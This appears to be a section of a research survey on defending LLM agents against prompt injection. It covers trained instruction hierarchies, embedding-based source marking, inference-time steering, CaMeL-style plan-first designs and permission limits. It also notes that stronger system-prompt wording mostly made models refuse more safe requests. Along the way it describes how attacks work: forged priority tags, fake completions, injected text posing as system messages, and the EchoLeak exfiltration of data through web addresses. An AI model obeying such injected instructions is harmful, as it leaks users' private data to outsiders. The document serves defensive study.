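ManyIH assumes that a trusted program assigns the numbers. But the tags are ordinary text, so an attacker could write one too. Guo and colleagues test such an attack, in which a user message lists invented system instructions with priority numbers higher than the real one's. Numbered ranks therefore need the same protection against forgery as role tags.

### Writing the ranking into the system prompt

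An operator who can't train a model might instead explain the ranking in the system prompt. Wallace and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5, and it protected the model far less than training did. Adding the explanation to the trained model sometimes helped further. In IHEval, a similar explanation barely changed the results.

Newer models respond better to system prompt warnings on average, but unevenly. McCauley and colleagues tested system prompts with no warning about tool output, a short warning and a detailed one. Average resistance to commands in tool results rose from 63.4% with no warning to 69.3% with the short one and 76.2% with the detailed one. Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0% to 88.9% with the detailed warning, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2%.

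*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, November 2026) tested 72 system prompts, some of which told the model to put higher-ranked instructions first. Those prompts raised the share of replies labeled "hierarchy preservation" from 1.32% to 9.12%. The judge model saw only the reply and applied the label only when the reply mentioned something like instruction priority, so the measure doesn't show how often models handled conflicts correctly. It missed replies that obeyed the operator without mentioning priority, and it could include replies that discussed priority but made the wrong choice. Many of the requests also contained no conflict.

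Their main finding concerns refusals. They compared *H*, the share of unsafe requests a model refused, with *F*, the share of safe requests it refused, using two standard measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones better, and a lower c means it refuses more of both. As the prompts became more explicit, c fell from 0.506 to 0.363 while d′ rose only from 2.36 to 2.41, so the change in wording mostly made the models more likely to refuse.

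Those requests tested safety rather than conflicts between sources, and the newest models in the study, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 of them. But the finding matches the trade-off in IH-Challenge, where the model that resisted attacks best also refused the most legitimate requests. An operator who strengthens the wording of a system prompt should therefore test it on ordinary requests as well as attacks.

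## Separate channels and limits outside the model

A model trained to rank sources still receives the operator's rule and the stranger's email in one sequence and has to judge which to follow. Developers can also change how the two texts reach the model, how the network represents them, or how much weight the operator's text carries while the model writes. Or they can accept that the model will sometimes follow the stranger's instructions and restrict what it can do afterwards. Those restrictions are more dependable, because researchers who adapted their attacks have broken most of the published defences they tested that depend on a model's judgement.

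### StruQ: reserved delimiters, a filter and training

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that takes the instruction and the data as two separate inputs, much as a parameterised database query does. A small program joins them in a fixed format, using reserved tokens as delimiters. It first deletes any text in the data that spells a delimiter, and repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one delimiter can join the characters on either side into another.

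The filter stops only exact imitations of the delimiters, so the researchers also trained the model. They began with ordinary examples, each with an instruction, some data and a good reply, and left half of them unchanged. In a quarter, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the remaining quarter, they also put a false answer and imitation delimiters before the borrowed instruction, which makes a fake completion. In every case, the target reply answered only the real instruction. The researchers didn't need to write malicious commands, because any instruction in the data field served the purpose.

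They then tested two models on 208 tasks, with an injected order to print a fixed word at the end of the data. The table gives attack success rates:

| Attack | Llama 7B | Llama 7B with StruQ | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Cancellation | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Fake completion, real delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Fake completion, near copies of the delimiters | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
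| Wording that a language model revises for each task | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Wording that software optimises using the model's internals | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The models were about as useful with StruQ as without it. A judge model rated Llama's replies above those of a reference model 67.2% of the time without StruQ and 67.6% with it, while Mistral's score fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

The last two rows show the weakness. About two-thirds of the commands revised by a language model were close in meaning to the real instruction, whereas the training examples used unrelated commands. The models seem to have learned to ignore out-of-place instructions better than ones that fit the task, such as a request for a mail assistant to forward some mail.

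### SecAlign: training on the wrong answer too

StruQ trains the model only on the right reply. Making that reply more likely does little to make any particular wrong reply less likely, because a language model can write so many different replies. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, therefore trains models on pairs of replies. For an input *x* containing an injected command, the wanted reply *y*₊ answers the real instruction and the unwanted reply *y*₋ answers the injected one. Software can build these pairs automatically by taking the injected command from another training example and using that example's correct answer as the unwanted reply.

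The training minimises this loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*)] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives a reply, π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it, β is a constant (0.1 in these experiments), and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than the frozen copy to give the wanted reply and less likely to give the unwanted one. This comparison keeps the model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

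On Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct, the strongest optimised attacks succeeded 89% and 97% of the time with no defence, 27% and 45% with StruQ, and 1% and 8% with SecAlign. SecAlign didn't reduce either model's usefulness, while StruQ lowered Llama 3's usefulness score by about 4.5 points. The attacker in these tests could see the model's internals, which an outsider sending an email usually can't. But the main attacks only tried to make the model print a particular word, as in StruQ's tests, and they targeted single tasks rather than an agent using tools.

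### Marking every token with its source

A role tag occupies a few tokens at the start of a message. At the five-thousandth token of a long email, the model can recover the source only by attending back to that tag, which competes for attention with all the text in between. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, expected this signal to fade in long inputs and worried that attackers could copy the tags, so they encoded the source in every token's embedding.

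A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Wu and colleagues added a second list that depends only on where the token came from:

input for token *m* = E_token[*x*ₘ] + E_source[*h*ₘ]

In this formula *x*ₘ is the token and *h*ₘ is its source, with 0 for the system instruction, 1 for the user, 2 for outside data and 3 for the model's own output. The word "forward" enters the network as a different list of numbers in the operator's rule than in the stranger's email. The application sets *h*ₘ from its own records, so nothing the stranger types can change it. The model still has to learn from training what the marks mean. Wu and colleagues reported that the marks improved average resistance by up to 15.75% against indirect injection and by up to 18.68% across a wider range of attacks.

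In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotated the embeddings of data tokens instead of adding a list of numbers to them. The software splits each of these embeddings into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*), a quarter turn. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. The rotation is fixed, so the model only has to learn how to use the difference. The researchers fine-tuned six models on ordinary instructions that included no attacks.

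A model gets a high separation score if it carries out an unrelated instruction placed in the instruction part of the input but not one placed in the data part. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with the same models using reserved delimiters. It also lowered the average success rate of injections from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. On the second test, the rate fell from 47.0% to 8.1% for Qwen3 8B, but only from 43.3% to 41.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. ASIDE had less effect on the success of direct attacks by users, and it made no difference on one of the four direct tests.

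Zverev and colleagues tested Wu and colleagues' added list and found that it did little better on average than delimiters. Probes of Llama 3.1 8B suggest a reason. With the added list, a probe could perfectly distinguish instructions from data in the first layers, but in later layers it did no better than on an ordinary model. With the rotation, instructions and data stayed easier to tell apart throughout the layers. To check that the rotation itself caused the resistance, Zverev and colleagues gave injected commands the embeddings of instructions and changed nothing else. The model then carried out the commands almost twice as often.

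A forged heading can't change a token's mark, but the mark only informs the model, and the model may still obey the email. Adding such marks requires modifying and retraining the network, which an operator who rents a hosted model can't do. ASIDE's tests also covered single requests with two kinds of text. The design suits an email program where messages are always data, but not an employee who tells the assistant to do whatever Anna asks. Zverev and colleagues left such cases for later work.

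### Adding weight to the operator's text during the reply

Experiments that increase attention to the system prompt showed that the prompt's influence on a reply is adjustable. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, turned this into a defence called V-Steer, which needs no training. An attention head's output can be written as:

o = Σₜ αₜ vₜ

αₜ is the head's weight on token *t*, and vₜ is the information stored there. Earlier methods raise αₜ for the system prompt, which takes weight from all the other tokens. V-Steer instead multiplies vₜ by more than 1 for the operator's instruction and by less than 1 for the conflicting one. It changes only the heads where the conflicting instruction contributes more than the operator's to the first word of the reply. V-Steer makes the change once, after the model has read the input, so the model writes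 at nearly its normal speed. Changing the attention weights can make writing up to 2.4 times slower.

The researchers tested V-Steer on conflicts between system and user instructions from the tests by Geng and colleagues. In one group of tests, Llama 3.1 70B followed the system's rule 4.9% of the time on its own, 31.7% when the system message added that the rule must always be followed, and 92.0% with V-Steer. In another group, V-Steer raised the rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 6.8% to 83.5%.

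V-Steer needs the locations of the text to strengthen and the text to weaken. In these tests the researchers knew where both rules were. The mail application has the location of the stranger's email but not of any command within it, and weakening the whole email could spoil the summary. The method also doesn't determine whose rule should take priority. When Zeng and colleagues reversed it to favour an intern's rule over a CEO's, it still worked.

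### Restating the policy after untrusted text

An operator who can't change the model's internals can use the recency effect with the sandwich defence. In the mail assistant, the application would add the employee's request and the ban on outside mail after the unread messages, so the stranger's command no longer comes last. Sending the operator's instruction last also helped in tests by Laddha and colleagues.

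The same recency effect helps an attacker whose text comes last. StruQ places its test commands at the end of the data because that position favours the attacker most, and an application without a reminder leaves that position open. Even with a reminder, if the assistant calls another tool, the new result arrives after the reminder, and a command in that result is again the most recent instruction. The application would have to repeat the policy after every result. An attacker can also imitate the reminder, and a model that readily accepts late corrections may accept the imitation.

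### What adaptive attackers did to published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They argued that researchers had mostly tested defences with fixed lists of old attacks or automatic methods that were not adapted to the defence. Their own attackers tried some wording, observed how the system responded, kept what worked and tried again. These attackers included programs and more than 500 people in an online contest.

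Attack success rates exceeded 90% against most of the twelve defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The table shows the results for defences relevant to the mail assistant. Meta SecAlign is a later, larger model built with an improved form of SecAlign.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request after the data | About 1% | Above 95% |
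| Marking text by its source with delimiters | About 1% | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Under 2% by hand-written attacks | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

The attack on the repeated request, like the best-known AgentDojo attack, presented the attacker's task as something that had to be done first. Repeating the user's request doesn't contradict this, and may even give the assistant more reason to carry out the supposed first step, so a reminder isn't enough. StruQ mostly failed against text that posed as a system message.

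Filters meant to detect an injection before the model acts on it did little better. Automated attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against careless attackers. Ahmed and colleagues combined input filters, a ranking of sources and checks on the reply, which cut attack success from 71.4% to 11.3% on 5,080 samples. The combined defense wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless samples.

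These results show what a determined attacker can achieve, not what a typical malicious email will. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large computing budget, and in the tests of filters the attacker could see how suspicious each attempt had looked. The stranger gets no such feedback from the company, but he could practise on his own copy of the same commercial assistant before sending anything.

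Later results are slightly more encouraging. Nasr and colleagues had learned from image classifiers to expect real gains only from training in which the attacks improve along with the model. OpenAI's IH-Challenge training in 2026 worked this way, and afterward people who adapted their attacks succeeded much less often, though still sometimes. In *INFUSE* (2026), which tested agents that run commands on a computer, the Meta SecAlign models were also measurably harder to attack than the Llama models they came from. Training can make attacks succeed less often, but an operator can't assume that it stops them all.

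### EchoLeak: what an override can cost

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outside attacker could use the flaw of that name in Microsoft 365 Copilot to obtain private data. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like routine business. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Hidden instructions in the email cause Copilot to put private details from those documents inside a web address in its answer. The employee's software then requests that address automatically, which sends the details to the attacker.

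Copilot could not send email on its own, but the attack leaked data through the display of an answer, which few people would think of as a way to send anything. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected commands, its rule that removed outside links and its list of approved sites.

The security company Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it privately in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory in June. There was no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in a ChatGPT research agent connected to Gmail. In that case the request came from OpenAI's systems, so a company monitoring its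 own network might not have detected it. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), researchers had found a comparable leak in Copilot in February 2024, although that leak required the user to click a link.

In each case the assistant could read private data, took in text from outsiders and had a way to send information out. Removing any one of these would have prevented the leak, whatever the model did. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside mail from internal documents in the model's input, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using external messages in some settings. Excluding those messages means the assistant may miss relevant mail.

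### CaMeL: a plan that outside text cannot change

Willison proposed in 2023 that an agent should divide its work between two models. A privileged model would read only trusted instructions and choose which tools to call, while a quarantined model would read untrusted text and have no tools. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, is a working system of this kind. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain its design, which would run as follows in the mail assistant:

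1. The privileged model receives the employee's request for a summary and a description of the available tools. It sees no mail.
2. It writes a short program that fetches the unread messages, passes them to the quarantined model to summarise and shows the result.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. The quarantined model reads everything, including the stranger's command, and returns some text.
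4. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks it against the operator's policies before any tool call.

Even if the stranger fools the quarantined model completely, the assistant won't forward the inbox, because the program has no step that forwards anything. If the program has branches, outside text can affect which one runs, but it can't add a step.

The policy checks matter when the program does include sending. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send a report to the address in Anna's latest message. The plan fixes the action, but the address comes from mail, and a forged message could supply a different one. *CapLite* (2026) adds a check on such values to a plan-first design for small models. Without the check, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. With it, the agents finished only about a quarter of their tasks, even without attacks.

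Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that they had extended to teams of agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it, even with no policies switched on. But CaMeL left a gap when one agent put its summary into a request to a second agent. The second agent read the summary as its user's instruction, so the attacker's command inside it became trusted text. In one test, this caused the second agent to email job applicants' details to an outsider, though every agent ran CaMeL. Passing such data through a separate channel reduced the success rate to 0.0%.

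This protection makes the system less useful. Tallam and Miller (2025) noted in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which used newer models, system-level defences including CaMeL generally held attack success below 7%, but they completed only about a quarter to two-thirds of the tasks when there was no attack, depending on the model. In the tests for *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was also significantly slower than prompts and filters. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness shrinks as models improve and was modest with the strongest models.

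Some tasks are hard for this design however capable the model is. If the employee says to do whatever Anna asks, nobody can write the plan before reading Anna's mail. *Learning to Inject* (2026) argues more generally that plan-first systems give up the flexibility that makes agents useful. In June 2025, Willison welcomed a set of design patterns that deliberately limit agents in this way, so that they cannot solve arbitrary tasks.

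Not every version of the idea works. INFUSE adapted CaMeL's principle into a gate on the commands an agent may run, and the gate hardly changed attack success. Progent, a different permission system, cut the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. INFUSE cautions that these results apply to its adaptations and not to every form of CaMeL or Progent. None of the twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* resembled CaMeL, so that study does not show how well such designs withstand attackers who adapt to them.

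### Fewer permissions and a request to confirm

Even without CaMeL, an operator can follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that summarises mail needs to read unread messages, but it doesn't need to send or delete mail or open the company's files. If staff also want it to send messages, the operator can have the mail program reject outside addresses. Because the mail program's code checks the recipient, instructions in an email can't override the ban.

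The operator can require the employee's approval for actions that the assistant must be able to take. Tallam and Miller suggest three levels. Reading open information would need only a basic check, changes within the user's own workspace would need a quick confirmation if outside data had influenced them, and sending mail or money would need stronger approval. They limit the number of requests because people who see too many start to approve them without reading them.

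The automated attacks in *Learning to Inject* had trouble with Claude Haiku 4.5, which consistently asked for clarification, and the paper suggests training models to ask before sensitive operations. But if the model decides when to ask, an attacker can also persuade it not to. Confirmation protects better when the mail program triggers it and shows the real recipient and text, since a model following an attacker's instructions might describe its action falsely.

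### The mail assistant with the limits in place

The table shows what each limit would still prevent if the stranger's email had fully taken over the model that reads the inbox. In the second column, the assistant has permission only to read mail, and in the fourth, a CaMeL-style program fixes the steps before any model reads the mail.

| What the stranger wants | Read-only access | Address check in the mail program | Plan fixed in advance | Approval by the employee |
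|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward the inbox to an outside address | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented, if the employee reads the request |
| Forward the inbox to a colleague | Prevented | Allowed | Prevented | Prevented, if the employee reads the request |
| Delete the inbox | Prevented | Allowed | Prevented | Prevented, if the employee reads the request |
| Leak private text through a link in the summary | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, since nothing asks for approval |
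| Give the employee a false summary | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, since nothing asks for approval |

The fourth row shows the route EchoLeak used. CaMeL checks the data that goes into tool calls, but Tallam and Miller point out that it doesn't inspect the agent's final output to the user. The company would need another limit, such as software that displays the summary as plain text and never loads outside addresses automatically.

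Restricting the assistant's permissions cannot prevent a false summary, because the assistant must be able to write summaries. It might leave out a customer's complaint or falsely report that a supplier's bank details have changed, and the employee might then make the payment to the wrong account. Tallam and Miller propose a further check that scans replies for suspicious instructions, but it would probably miss a plausible lie. A better limit is to have the quarantined model summarise each email in a separate run and to show the sender's address, taken from the mail program, beside each summary. The stranger could then distort only the summary of his own email, where he could have told the same lie directly. However, the assistant could no longer connect information across emails.
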